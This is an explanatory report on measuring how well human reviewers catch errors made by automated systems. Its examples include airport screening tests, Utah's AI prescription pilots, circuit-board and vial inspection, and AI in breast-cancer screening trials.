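According to a later GAO update, the TSA analysed several months of results in 2017 and concluded that threat image projection was an effective way to keep screeners vigilant. The TSA also decided that the results were a poor guide for designing training, because the threats appear at random. The analysis doesn't establish that projection makes screeners better at finding real weapons. Testing that would require comparing similar checkpoints with and without it.

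Projection tests only what a screener notices on the screen. To test the rest of the checkpoint, the TSA sends people through with prohibited items. In 2015 it hired a contractor to repeat these covert tests at 40 airports where local TSA staff had been running them, and officers did worse on the contractor's tests. TSA officials suspected that the local tests had not stayed secret. Staff at seven of the ten airports GAO contacted said it was hard to find role players the officers wouldn't recognise. Anyone who runs seeded tests should occasionally have an outsider run them too. A large drop in scores is a sign that reviewers have learned to spot the usual tests.

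### A second look at real cases

In a blind second review, another reviewer examines a sample of cases without knowing what the first reviewer decided, and preferably without seeing the machine's answer. This tests the first review on real errors instead of planted ones.

Suppose a second inspector re-examines the 500 highest-scoring passed boards from each of ten batches and finds 45 defective boards, 36 of which the first inspector had also found. This suggests that the first inspector catches about 80% of the defects in this group, even though nobody knew beforehand how many there were. If some defects are hard for both inspectors to see, the true figure is lower. The extra inspection would take about 83 hours, so most organisations could do it only occasionally.

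The second reviewer needs to see cases where the first reviewer and the machine agreed, as well as those where they didn't. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes a review that added a second opinion only after disagreements. Doctronic's AI renews existing prescriptions, and the company's physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals it recommended. When a physician wanted more information first, a second physician looked at the case. In 97% of cases, at least one physician found the renewal appropriate.

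Checking only the disagreements could raise that figure but never lower it. If second physicians had also reviewed the renewals that the first physicians accepted, and objected to 5% of them, only about 86% of all renewals would have had no objection from anyone.

*Healthcare AI*, a set of slides from the State of Utah for its medical licensing board, gives a better comparison, reporting that clinicians agreed with Doctronic's AI as often as they agreed with each other. The AI is therefore doing reasonably well by their standards. But this doesn't show how often the clinicians and the AI all overlook the same problem.

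### Tracing harm back to its source

People discover some errors only when a product fails or a patient gets worse. For each case, the overseer should find out whether a reviewer cleared it after the machine flagged it, a reviewer checked it after the machine passed it, or nobody looked at it. In the factory, a returned board that a reviewer had cleared might point to rushed checking. Several returned boards that nobody had checked, all with chips from the new supplier, would point to an exception. This works only if the factory can match a board's serial number to the machine's score, the software version and the reviewer's decision.

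A lack of reported harm is weaker evidence, because many errors come to light late or never. It may also reflect the reviewers' work rather than the machine's. About three months into Doctronic's pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported that neither the company nor the public had told the state of any serious safety incidents. But a medical professional still had to authorise every request during that time, so the record can't show what the AI would have done alone.

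### Detecting changes in the system or its inputs

A good test result can go out of date when the maker updates the software, a camera gets dirty or the factory changes supplier. Engineers call the resulting change in a system's inputs or performance "drift".

Overseers can often detect a drop in specificity by tracking daily totals. The factory's system normally flags about 585 boards a day, and random variation should leave nearly every day's total between about 515 and 655. If specificity fell from 95% to 94%, the system would flag 684, which the overseer would notice at once. But the drop in sensitivity described earlier, from 90% to 80%, would barely change the total, so the factory still needs its samples of passed boards.

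A fixed reference set helps the overseer find out why the daily totals have changed. The overseer keeps images of several hundred boards with known status and runs them through the system every week and after each update. If the answers for these images change, the system has changed. If they stay the same while the daily totals move, the overseer should look for a change in the boards or the cameras.

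The override rate is useful for spotting sudden changes, which need an explanation even if the rate's level proves little. In Utah, companies running such pilots must regularly report how often physicians agree with the AI and how often the AI hands a case to a person.

Deliberate changes to a system also need new tests. When Doctronic's AI declined to renew a prescription and passed the case to a physician, the physician considered this too cautious 31% of the time. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more renewals. That may be sensible, but the 91% agreement rate comes from renewals that the more cautious version recommended. The additional renewals would need their own period of full review.

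### When to loosen the review

Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that Utah began a pilot in October 2026 that lets Nolla Health's AI issue new prescriptions, with three stages of physician review. According to ASCO AI in Oncology, a physician approves every prescription in the first stage, which is limited to 100 patients. In the second stage, which covers 500 patients, the AI prescribes on its own and a physician reviews its decisions afterwards. In the third, physicians review only a weekly sample. The AI can prescribe only approved acne treatments that patients apply to the skin, and it can't treat severe acne.

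Even a perfect record in the early stages would leave some uncertainty. If each patient counts as one independent trial and the true error rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* patients is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest error rate that would still produce a perfect record 5% of the time is

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*

Finding no errors in 100 patients is compatible with an error rate as high as about 3%, and finding none in 500 with a rate as high as about 0.6%. An error rate of 0.6% may be acceptable for a mild skin cream, but probably not for a drug that can cause fatal bleeding. If a serious harm affects one patient in 1,000, there is about a 61% chance that it won't appear among 500 patients.

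The calculation also assumes that the physicians notice every error. If they catch only 80%, the error rate could be as high as about 0.75% even when they find no errors in 500 patients. If they catch 20%, it could be as high as about 3%. Before loosening the review, the state would ideally measure how often physicians catch errors planted in test cases, such as a patient whose answers conceal a reason to avoid the drug.

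The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that a pilot can apply to leave the first stage only after physicians have agreed with the AI at least 95% of the time and the AI has not missed a single "hard stop", a rule that blocks it from treating certain patients, such as those who are pregnant. The hard-stop requirement is the stronger test because the rules are explicit, so an auditor can check the records against them. If physicians agreed with the AI in 95 of 100 cases, the long-run rate could plausibly be anywhere from 89% to 98%, and physicians who approve nearly everything would also produce that level of agreement.

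Published accounts of the stages differ. The state describes two physicians approving each prescription at first, then weekly reviews, then monthly audits of at least 10% of cases. ASCO AI in Oncology describes one physician, then daily reviews, then weekly samples. The difference affects how quickly anyone would notice a problem. If 5% of prescriptions were wrong, a weekly check of ten would have about a 40% chance of including a wrong one, and four weekly checks would have about an 87% chance.

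The number of cases needed also depends on how varied they are. Doctronic's physicians were to check the first 250 patients' renewals before they took effect and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. But Doctronic's AI covers about 190 drugs, so 250 renewals spread evenly would include only one or two per drug. Utah has since changed the agreement so that each group of drugs moves to the second phase only after 250 prescriptions within that group. The factory should likewise count each type of case separately, so that it can loosen its checks for misplaced parts without loosening them for chips from a new supplier.

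The consumer advocacy group Public Citizen (2026) objected in a letter to the state that designs like these make human review "episodic rather than continuous". The objection is fair when a single error could do serious harm, because a weekly sample will usually come too late to help that patient. When errors are mild and reversible, checking a well-designed sample can be more informative than approving every case, because a physician with ten cases to check can examine each one properly.

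### When to redesign the review or stop the system

The overseer should decide before testing which results will force a change, because a bad score is easy to explain away. Suppose the factory requires a catch rate of at least 70%. If reviewers find 40 of 50 seeded errors, the confidence interval starts at 67%, so they haven't clearly met the requirement and the factory should keep testing. If they find only 20, the interval runs from about 28% to 54%, and the factory should change the time per board, the display or the information reviewers receive.

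Reviewers can also reach an acceptable total while missing every defect of one kind. If they find 40 of 50 defects, they might have found all 40 ordinary ones and none of the ten cracked chips. Telling them to try harder probably wouldn't help if the cracks don't show in the image. The factory should send boards with those chips for an electrical test.

If the reviewers and machine together do worse than the machine alone, the review is causing harm. In the example where a missed defect costs $2,000, reviewers lost $18,000 by overruling nine correct flags and saved only $9,600 by rescuing 480 good boards. The factory could keep the review but require an electrical test before anyone clears a flagged board. If the reviewers and machine together do worse than people working alone, the factory should go back to manual inspection until it has a better system.

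Under Utah's rules, a severe adverse event pauses the AI's independent prescribing and brings back physician review of every case. This is a sensible default, but it protects patients only if physicians can catch the kind of error that caused the harm. If they miss that kind of error when it is deliberately planted in test cases, the organisation should switch the system off for cases where it could occur until it finds another way to detect it.

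## Reviewing automated inspection in factories

A factory that goes back from automated to manual inspection will still miss defects, because human inspectors miss a lot of them too. Researchers have studied how many defects inspectors miss, and why, since the early twentieth century. Their results help show which parts of inspection a factory should automate.

### How well people inspect unaided

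*The Role of Visual Inspection in the 21st Century* (See, Drury and colleagues, 2017) reports that inspectors get about one case in 1,000 wrong at best, mainly on very simple accept-or-reject tasks. Most inspection is more complex, and error rates are typically 20% to 30%. Misses are much more common than false alarms. Some tasks are even harder, such as using a liquid dye to reveal flaws in a part's surface, where inspectors find only about half of the flaws.

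The 20% to 30% figure dates from 1975, but later work broadly agrees with it. *Improving Manufacturing Applications of Machine Learning by Understanding Defect Classification* (Blondheim, 2021) cites studies in which people missed 20% to 50% of defects. In *Visual Inspection Reliability for Precision Manufactured Parts* (See, 2015), 82 inspectors of nuclear weapons parts checked 140 parts for eight kinds of defect. They rejected 85% of the defective parts, compared with an industry average of 80%, but they also rejected 35% of the good ones.

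Those two figures imply a d′ of roughly 1.4. With the same d′, inspectors who rejected only 5% of the good parts would have found only about 41% of the defective ones. A factory that compares its inspectors with the 80% average therefore also needs to know how many good parts they reject. People sometimes quote the average as a measure of accuracy across all parts, as Sundaram and Zeid (2023) do in *Artificial Intelligence-Based Smart Quality Inspection for Manufacturing* when they call 80% the "overall inspection accuracy" in industry. On a line with 1% defective parts, inspectors like those in See's experiment would judge only about 65% of parts correctly.

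See and colleagues take their list of what causes inspection errors from *Visual inspection* (2012), an earlier Sandia National Laboratories review by See. The causes include features of the task, such as how rare or faint the defects are, as well as lighting, the inspector's eyesight, training and pressure from colleagues. Inspectors miss defects when they have too little time per part and raise false alarms when they have too much. The engineers who design a product often also write its inspection procedure, and they tend to assume that inspectors will find every defect.

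Hiring better inspectors is difficult because nobody knows how to identify them. In research on more than 1,000 US airport screeners, no test or group of tests explained more than 4% of the differences in how accurately they searched bags. When See used inspectors' own confidence to decide which parts needed another inspection, it did not work well.

These figures transfer poorly from one task to another. *Assessment of the Effect of Cleanliness on the Visual Inspection of Aircraft Engine Blades* (2021) found that accuracy depended on how clean the blade was and the type of defect. The inspectors' expertise, eyesight and experience had no significant effect. A factory should measure its own inspectors on its own defects, and treat 20% to 30% as a warning about what it may find.

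When only one part in a million is defective, even a good inspector is of little use. In such cases, See and colleagues recommend monitoring the production process instead. For example, if the average width of a part has drifted towards its limit, defects will become more common, even if nobody has found one yet.

### Search, then decision

Inspection has four steps: presenting the item, searching it for possible flaws, deciding whether each flaw is serious enough to reject the item, and acting on that decision. Searching and deciding are the hardest. A widely used model treats them separately:

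share of defects found = chance of locating the flaw × chance of rejecting it once located

An inspector who locates 80% of flaws and correctly rejects 95% of those catches 76% of the defects. Perfect judgement would raise this only to 80%, while perfect search would raise it to 95%. This model, which multiplies the two rates, predicted real inspectors' performance well in nearly all of 11 data sets, according to See and colleagues, who also report that search is usually the weaker step for people.

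*Human and machine performance in an inspection task* (Drury and Sinclair, 1983) tested inspectors and then a prototype machine on 162 metal cylinders. The machine located most of the faults but was less consistent than the inspectors at separating acceptable faults from unacceptable ones. The inspectors did significantly better overall.

The obvious solution was to let the machine search and the person decide, and several experiments found that some combination of this kind worked. According to See and colleagues, Hou, Lin and Drury (1993) found that people, sensors and computers together typically did better than any of them alone. Mital, Govindaraju and Subramani (1998), in *A comparison between manual and hybrid methods in parts inspection*, found that a hybrid method took much less time and led to fewer errors than manual inspection.

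But strictly dividing the work, so that the computer searches and the person decides, may not be the best combination. Jiang, Gramopadhye and colleagues (2003), in *Evaluation of best system performance*, compared this arrangement with people working alone and with a system in which people and the computer shared both tasks. The shared system did best, probably in part because a person who looks only where the computer points can't find flaws the computer missed. For example, if the computer locates 90% of flaws and the inspector rejects 95% of those, together they catch about 86%. If the inspector also searches, independently locating 80% of flaws, and the rejection rate stays the same, they catch about 93%.

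These experiments used old technology, and machines are no longer clearly worse than people at deciding. The AI in the Siemens heatmap experiment, for example, made only about five mistakes on 200 boards. But a strict division still has the same weakness, because that weakness doesn't depend on how well the machine judges what it finds.

### A circuit board on the inspection line

Circuit-board factories mostly use the strict division. After an oven has melted the solder, an automated optical inspection (AOI) machine photographs the board and measures, for example, how far each part has shifted or rotated. Any measurement outside the limits set by an engineer raises an alarm. Boards without alarms go on to the next stage, while a reviewer called a verifier checks each suspect spot on the rest and either confirms the defect or dismisses the alarm as a "false call".

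The large majority of alarms from automated optical inspection (AOI) machines are false. *Detecting Manufacturing Defects in PCBs via Data-Centric Machine Learning* (Rao, Heidary and Williams, 2023) analysed nine days of data that the electronics company Bitron published on 15,387 circuit boards. The AOI machine raised about 21,500 alarms, and the human verifier confirmed about 4% of them. *Data of automated optical inspection of surface-mounted technology electronic production* (Pfab, Eichler and colleagues, 2024) presents 132 days of verifiers' decisions, in which a large majority of the flagged boards were also good. Siemens, which sells software to reduce false alarms, says up to 95% of alarms are false.

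The high share is partly deliberate. A missed defect costs much more than a needless check, so engineers set the limits cautiously.

Suppose an automated optical inspection (AOI) machine raises 1,000 alarms, of which 50 are real defects. A verifier who confirms 90% of those 50 lets through five defects that the machine flagged. If the machine detects 90% of all defects, it also missed five or six that the verifier never sees. Even a perfect verifier would therefore stop only about half of the defects that escape.

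Siemens also says that an operator has a 30% chance of missing a real error, which would mean 15 released defects instead of five. This is a vendor's figure, and it may not be specific to alarm verification, because it is so close to the general figure for manual inspection.

*AOI for Process Control*, an undated article by Blake, an engineer at a circuit-board maker, describes how defects escape at each stage of inspection. During setup, the operator may exclude part of the board by mistake or teach the machine from a flawed board. If every later board has the same flaw, the machine never reports it. During scanning, operators who are tired of false calls may choose a less sensitive setting. During verification, the person may turn the board the wrong way round and examine the wrong spot, but Blake attributes most misses at this stage to fatigue, because people who have dismissed a long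 run of false calls dismiss the real one out of habit. Even a confirmed defect can escape if somebody repairs it badly.

Blake wrote from experience with early machines and gave no measurements. The explanation fits the laboratory research on rare targets, but good field data are hard to get because factories seldom check what verifiers dismiss. In the Bitron data, a second person examined the confirmed defects under a microscope and found that about a fifth were not defects, so the factory would have scrapped good parts. (Rao and colleagues word this share differently in one place, but this reading matches their description of the line.) The second person did not examine the roughly 20,600 alarms that the verifier had dismissed, so the check could not reveal any defective parts that the factory had released.

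A second verifier could recheck the dismissed alarms, but would have a harder job than the first. In the example, 50 of the first verifier's 1,000 alarms are real, or 5%. If the first verifier dismisses all 950 false alarms and mistakenly dismisses five real ones, the second sees 955 alarms, of which about 0.5% are real. *The Two-Inspector Problem* describes this as the "fault rate effect", in which people detect a smaller share of defects at each successive stage of reinspection. The factory would probably learn more from rechecking a small sample of dismissed alarms, mixed with some known defects, than from a complete second pass.

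### Injectable medicines

Makers of injectable medicines have to inspect every container, because a stray particle can inflame tissue or block a blood vessel. Many then check a sample of the containers that passed, with different limits for critical, major and minor defects, as *Science-Based Risk Assessment for the Categorization of Visual Inspection Defects* (2025) explains.

Factories inspect vials in three ways. In manual inspection, a person gently swirls each vial and looks at it against a black and a white background. In semi-automated inspection, a machine spins and presents the vial, but a person still looks for defects and decides whether it passes. In automated inspection, the machine does all of this. It spins the vial, takes a series of pictures and compares them to distinguish particles, which drift through the liquid, from scratches on the glass, which stay still.

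Factories usually use the Knapp test, which Julius Knapp and Harold Kushner introduced in 1980, to decide whether an automated inspection machine is good enough. Inspectors examine the same vials many times, without knowing their earlier verdicts, to measure how often people reject each one. The vials that people reject at least 70% of the time form the "reject zone". The machine then inspects the same vials repeatedly. It passes if its average rejection rate in the reject zone is at least as high as the inspectors'.

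The test treats human inspection as a matter of probability, and a machine doesn't have to be perfect to pass. But the test doesn't measure whether the machine finds particles that people rarely notice, because those particles never enter the reject zone. The average can also hide a type of defect that the machine consistently misses. Suppose there are 40 vials in the reject zone, which people reject 88% of the time. A machine that always rejects 37 of them and never rejects the other three scores 92.5% and passes, even if those three all contain the same kind of fibre.

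*Comparing visual inspection methods for parenteral products in hospital pharmacy* (Jambon, Forat and colleagues, 2024) shows how large such blind spots can be. At a hospital in Lyon, three technicians inspected 16 vials, ten of which contained glass, fibres or stopper fragments. The technicians used manual and semi-automated methods, and an automated machine inspected each vial 30 times.

| | Technicians, both methods | Machine, 50 ml vials | Machine, 10 ml vials |
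|---|---|---|---|
| Defective vials passed | 0% | 23% | 95% |
| Good vials rejected | 0% | 22% | 42% |

The original paper's formulas swap the usual meanings of "false positive" and "false negative", but the results for individual vials show that its table uses the usual ones. The abstract gives the detection rate for visible particles as 28%, which matches the machine's result for fibres alone. Across all ten defective vials, the rate was about 41%.

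The machine found the glass and stopper fragments every time in the larger vials but never in the smaller ones. In the larger vials, it missed fibres on more than half of its attempts. Jambon and colleagues were surprised that the machine did worse with less liquid. They think it can mistake air bubbles for particles. The machine was also slower and more expensive than the alternatives, taking eight minutes to inspect 24 vials and costing €88,000. The semi-automated method took three minutes, and its equipment cost €20,000.

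The comparison probably overstates how well the technicians inspect. They had trained on a set of 41 vials that included the 16 in the test, and more than half of the test vials were defective, so they had no reason to assume that a vial was free of defects. Repeating an inspection 30 times also doesn't make up for having so few vials. The results are good evidence against using this machine alone in this pharmacy, which makes small batches of different medicines, but they are little help in judging a machine that a drug company has tuned for one product.

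### Using a second AI to filter the alarms

Some circuit-board factories now put a second AI between the AOI machine and the verifier. It dismisses the alarms it classifies as false, and the verifier sees only the rest. In EMSNow's *The false call killer*, an interview about one such product, the company's representative says a 50% to 90% reduction in false alarms is realistic. Siemens reports in a case study that its filter improved first-pass yield, the share of boards that get through without being stopped, by 42% at its Rastatt plant. But a filter that dismissed every alarm would improve both figures even more, so a buyer also needs to know what share of the real defects the filter dismisses.

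Pfab and Rothering (2025), in *Towards Improved Research Methodologies for Industrial AI*, measured this using data from a real production line, in which about 99% of the alarms were false. They required a filter to remove at least 40% of the false alarms while letting through no more than 1% of the real defects. They built several filters from the first half of the data, testing each on a randomly chosen fifth of that half. Two filters met both requirements on average, although the results varied widely between runs. Pfab and Rothering then tried these two on the second half of the data, in five successive slices, as if the factory had put them to work:

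| | False alarms removed | Real defects let through |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | At least 40% | At most 1% |
| First filter, later data | 42–78% | 5–9% |
| Second filter, later data | 40–76% | 10–15% |

Both filters let through far too many defects from the first slice onwards. The original test was misleading because its boards came from the same period as the training boards, and later boards were different. Pfab and Rothering found that most comparable research either splits its data at random or doesn't explain the split. A factory should therefore ask for a test on boards made after the training data ended.

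Like overall accuracy, the F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity, can mislead. *Region-Aware Multi-View Inspection Using Deep Learning and Domain-Informed Decision Fusion* (2026) describes a filter that raised one detector's F1 score from 46% to 78%, but Pfab and Rothering calculate that even a filter with an F1 score of 99.5% could fail their requirements. An overly aggressive filter may also suppress real defects, according to the 2026 paper.

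For the factory with 1,000 alarms and 50 real defects, a filter that removes 60% of the false alarms would have these effects if the verifier still confirms 90% of the real defects they see:

| | Alarms to check | Defects the filter dismisses | Defects the verifier releases | Total released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 1,000 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Filter lets through 1% | about 430 | 0.5 | 5 | 5.5 |
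| Filter lets through 10% | 425 | 5 | 4.5 | 9.5 |

The verifier might well do better with a filter. It leaves fewer alarms to tire them and raises the share of real ones from 5% to about 11%, which should make people more willing to report a defect. To make up for the real defects the better filter dismisses, the verifier would have to confirm only about 91% of those the filter passes on, instead of 90% without a filter, but with the worse filter they would have to confirm all of them.

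The case for a filter is stronger where verification is poor. A verifier who confirms 70% of real defects releases 15 out of 50. If the worse filter raised the share confirmed to 85%, the total released would fall to about 12. The gain depends on how much better people check when they see fewer false alarms. The vendors' accounts of "alarm fatigue" are plausible, but they don't measure that improvement.

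Filters also make their own failures harder to see. To monitor a filter, the factory needs to know which alarms were real, and it learns this from the verifier's checks, which the filter exists to reduce. Pfab and Rothering suggest sending the verifier a random sample of the dismissed alarms. If the worse filter dismisses five real defects a day, a 10% sample has a 41% chance of including at least one of them. Over ten days, that chance rises to more than 99%. The verifier would have to check about 58 of the 575 alarms that the filter dismisses each day, which seems a reasonable amount of extra work.

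### When the verifier's answer is wrong

Engineers usually train and test these filters on verifiers' past decisions, some of which are wrong. In the example without a filter, the five real defects that the verifier released go into the records as false alarms. A filter trained on those records learns to dismiss similar defects, and when engineers test it against the same kind of records, those dismissals count as correct.

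Blondheim describes a related problem with metal castings. If the specification allows holes of up to 2 mm, an inspector scraps a casting with a 2.1 mm hole and accepts one with a 1.9 mm hole. The inspector records only "scrap" or "acceptable", so the AI has to learn from two nearly identical castings with opposite labels. If inspectors also miss many of the holes, the AI may make so many errors that it isn't worth installing.

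Some of a machine's apparent false alarms may be real defects that people missed. In *A Real-Time On-Device Defect Detection Framework for Laser Power-Meter Sensors* (2025), most of the AI's apparent false alarms were on sensors that inspectors had labelled good but that had faint, real defects. The AI missed six of the 96 sensors that people had labelled defective, mostly because the damage was very faint or close to the edge.

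It isn't clear whether the inspectors failed to see the faint defects or saw them and considered them acceptable. The developers recommend adding such borderline defects to the specification, which suggests that the specification was part of the problem. Better lighting or a marked region can help inspectors find defects they would otherwise miss, but a disagreement about what to reject needs a clearer rule. Relabelling only the alarms would also make the AI look better than it is, since any defect that both it and the inspectors missed would still count as a good sensor.

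Before installing a filter, a factory should have two people independently re-examine a sample of old dismissed alarms, with an electrical test where possible. It could then run the filter for several weeks without letting it dismiss anything, and compare its decisions with the verifier's. To be reasonably sure that the filter would dismiss no more than 1% of real defects, the factory would need to test it on about 300 of them and find that it would have dismissed none. At Bitron's rate of about 95 confirmed defects a day, that would take just over three days, but a trial that short would not show how well the filter works when the boards change.

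### A robot on an appliance line

Automation can change what inspectors do. *AI-Driven Collaborative Assembly Line Inspection* (2026) describes a pilot in which a robot arm with a camera checked kitchen appliances on an active assembly line at a Silverline factory. The time for each quality check fell from 82 to 61 seconds, and eye-tracking showed that operators looked at the part 82% less often during inspection.

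The developers count the second figure as a benefit because it indicates less visual work. They may be right if the robot finds the defects that the operators used to find. But the figure would be the same if the operators had stopped checking, and they would then be unlikely to notice a defect that the robot missed. Planting defects of a kind that the robot is known to miss would show whether the operators were still checking.

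## Reviewing AI readings of medical images

Many cancers missed in breast screening come to light within a few years, and cancer registries record them, whereas factories seldom learn about the defects that everyone missed. Researchers have therefore been able to test human review of mammograms (breast X-rays) on hundreds of thousands of women.

In many European programmes, two radiologists read each mammogram independently. If either finds it suspicious, a third reader or a group decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. Fewer than 1% of women have cancer at any one screening, so the radiologists, like the people checking the factory's passed boards, are looking for a rare problem.

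An interval cancer is one that screening did not find and that a doctor diagnoses before the next screening. Interval cancers are the closest thing to a count of missed cancers, but many were not visible at the time of screening. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists looked again at the earlier mammograms of 119 women with interval cancers. In 69% of cases they found no sign of cancer even in hindsight, so more careful reading would not have helped.

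### The first computer aids

From the late 1990s, hospitals used software called computer-aided detection (CAD) to mark suspicious spots on mammograms. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* (2003), 19 radiologists read 120 old mammograms, 31 of them from women who were diagnosed with cancer before their next screening. With the software's marks, they identified the cancer in 42% of readings, up from 32%. But they also wanted to recall healthy women in 24% of readings, up from 17%.

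That is a poor bargain when cancer is rare. In a programme with five cancers per 1,000 women, the same changes would mean finding about half a cancer more per 1,000 women and recalling about 70 more healthy women. (The real effect would probably be smaller, since radiologists usually recall far fewer women at work than they did in this test.)

Two large American studies examined computer-aided detection (CAD) in practice. *Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography* (Fenton et al., 2007) covered 43 facilities, seven of which began using CAD. At those seven, specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2% and biopsies rose by about 20%, with no clear increase in cancers found. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman et al., 2015) compared about 500,000 mammograms read with CAD and 130,000 read without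 it. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 women either way. Neither study assigned CAD at random, so a small benefit could have gone unnoticed, though probably not a large one.

The main problem was that the software made too many marks. In the 2003 test, it made an average of 2.8 marks per woman and marked the mammograms of 82% of the women without cancer. At a rate of five cancers per 1,000 women, only about one marked mammogram in 160 would have contained a cancer, even if the software had marked every cancer. As with the factory's flags, so many false alarms can lead people to dismiss correct ones too.

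*Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions* (2008) found that radiologists were more likely to recall women whose mammograms the software had marked, whether or not the women had cancer. Some of this overlap is unavoidable, because the software can mark a harmless spot that a radiologist would also find suspicious.

CAD also saved no work, since a radiologist still had to read every image and then consider the software's marks. In *Computer-Aided Detection of Breast Cancer* (2008), Muralidhar, Haygood and colleagues nevertheless predicted that CAD would become more important. They were broadly right, but the change required much more accurate software, trained on far more images, and new ways of using it.

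### Five ways to divide the reading

Hospitals and researchers now use AI to read medical images in at least five ways. In all of them, a person can overrule the AI's false alarms, so the main difference is what happens when the AI misses something.

| Arrangement | What the AI does | Who can catch a cancer the AI misses |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser | Shows marks or a score to a radiologist reading the scan | The radiologist, who may search unmarked areas less carefully |
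| One of two readers | Gives a separate verdict in place of one radiologist | The remaining radiologist |
| Triage | Decides whether one or two radiologists read the scan | One radiologist if the score is low, two if it is high |
| Rule-out | Clears low-risk scans with no human reading | Nobody, if the AI has cleared the scan |
| Safety net | Questions a radiologist's "normal" verdict on a scan it finds suspicious | Whoever would have read the scan anyway |

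Of the ways to use AI, having it advise radiologists changes their work least. *Artificial intelligence in breast imaging*, a guide from the European Society of Breast Imaging, describes a test in which AI advice raised radiologists' sensitivity from 83% to 86% and their specificity from 77% to 79%, while reading time stayed about the same. However, Dratsch and colleagues showed that wrong AI ratings can mislead even very experienced radiologists.

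When AI replaces one of two readers, the radiologist can read a scan without seeing the AI's result, so neither influences the other. In the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study, which tested this, the radiologists did not know the AI's results, and any scan that the AI scored above a set threshold went to the group discussion even if no radiologist had flagged it (*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*). One radiologist plus the AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists and recalled 4% fewer women, according to Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. However, if the AI misses a cancer, only one radiologist can catch it instead of two.

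When AI is used as a safety net, it checks the person's reading instead of the other way around. This can't help with a cancer that the AI misses, but it needn't make that cancer more likely to go undetected.

### The MASAI trial

The best evidence on triage comes from MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it assigned 53,043 women to AI-supported screening and 52,872 to the usual reading by two radiologists, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

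The AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, published the final results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. The first row of this table comes from an earlier analysis of the same trial, which *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* summarises:

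| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists also had 44% less reading to do. Specificity was equal, so about 1.5% of healthy women in each group had a false alarm. Sánchez reports that in an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, the recall rate was 2.2% with AI and 2.0% without it.

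The trial mainly tested whether interval cancers became much more common with AI. Their rate was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had decided in advance to accept an upper limit of 20% higher, so the trial narrowly met its target. This is good evidence that triage is not much worse than two radiologists on this measure, but it doesn't establish that triage prevents interval cancers.

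The rise in sensitivity is hard to interpret. About 75 more women in the AI group had cancer found at screening, but only about 11 fewer had interval cancers. Most of the extra cancers would therefore not otherwise have come to light before the next screening. Some would presumably have been found at that screening, when they were larger and harder to treat. Others may have grown so slowly that they would never have caused harm, and finding these is called overdiagnosis. Both kinds raise sensitivity, because it is calculated as the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those and the interval cancers.

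The European position paper interprets the extra cancers optimistically because most were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. That is encouraging, but slow-growing cancers can also fit that description. If the AI is finding dangerous cancers early, later screening rounds should find fewer advanced ones.

MASAI also can't show how much of the benefit came from the marks and how much from concentrating second readings on high-risk scans. Its results also don't automatically apply to later versions of the software. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* tested the version used in MASAI and a newer one on Norwegian mammograms. The older version gave a score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening, and the newer one to 93.5%. Under MASAI's rule, the update would halve the share of these cancers that only one radiologist reads.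 But both versions scored more than half of the interval cancers below 10, so the update would do little to bring a second reader to the scans that people already find hardest.

### PRAIM and the safety net

PRAIM, a study by Eisemann and colleagues, followed 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites from July 2021 to February 2023. Two radiologists read each mammogram, and each could choose whether to use software from the company Vara, whose researchers helped run the study. The software tagged more than half of the scans "normal" in the list of cases to read. If a radiologist judged a scan to be normal but the software rated it highly suspicious, a "safety net" feature showed an alert, marked the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider.

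In the group with AI, the safety net flagged 2,233 "normal" readings. Radiologists changed their minds on 1,077 of them, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. About 38% of these recalls found a cancer, compared with about 14% of all recalls in the group. Radiologists therefore accepted some alerts and rejected others, although the history of CAD might have led one to fear that they would accept or ignore them all. The alerts were also much rarer than CAD's marks, appearing for fewer than 1% of women.

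Eisemann and colleagues write that these 204 cancers would otherwise have gone undetected. That may be slightly overstated, because a second radiologist also read each scan and could have flagged some of them. It is also not yet clear how many of the 1,156 alerts that radiologists rejected were correct, but follow-up of those women will show this.

With AI, radiologists found an estimated 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Recall rates were similar. But this was not a randomised trial, and some radiologists complicated the comparison by using the AI software to work through the scans tagged "normal", then switching to their usual software for the rest. This left the group without AI with a higher proportion of suspicious scans.

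The researchers adjusted for this using the AI's tag and the identities of the radiologists who read each scan. Before the adjustment, the increase was only about 8%. The adjustment is reasonable and the result held up in several checks, but more than half of the estimated benefit depends on it. PRAIM is best seen as evidence from a wider range of clinics that supports MASAI, and as a detailed record of how radiologists respond to a safety net.

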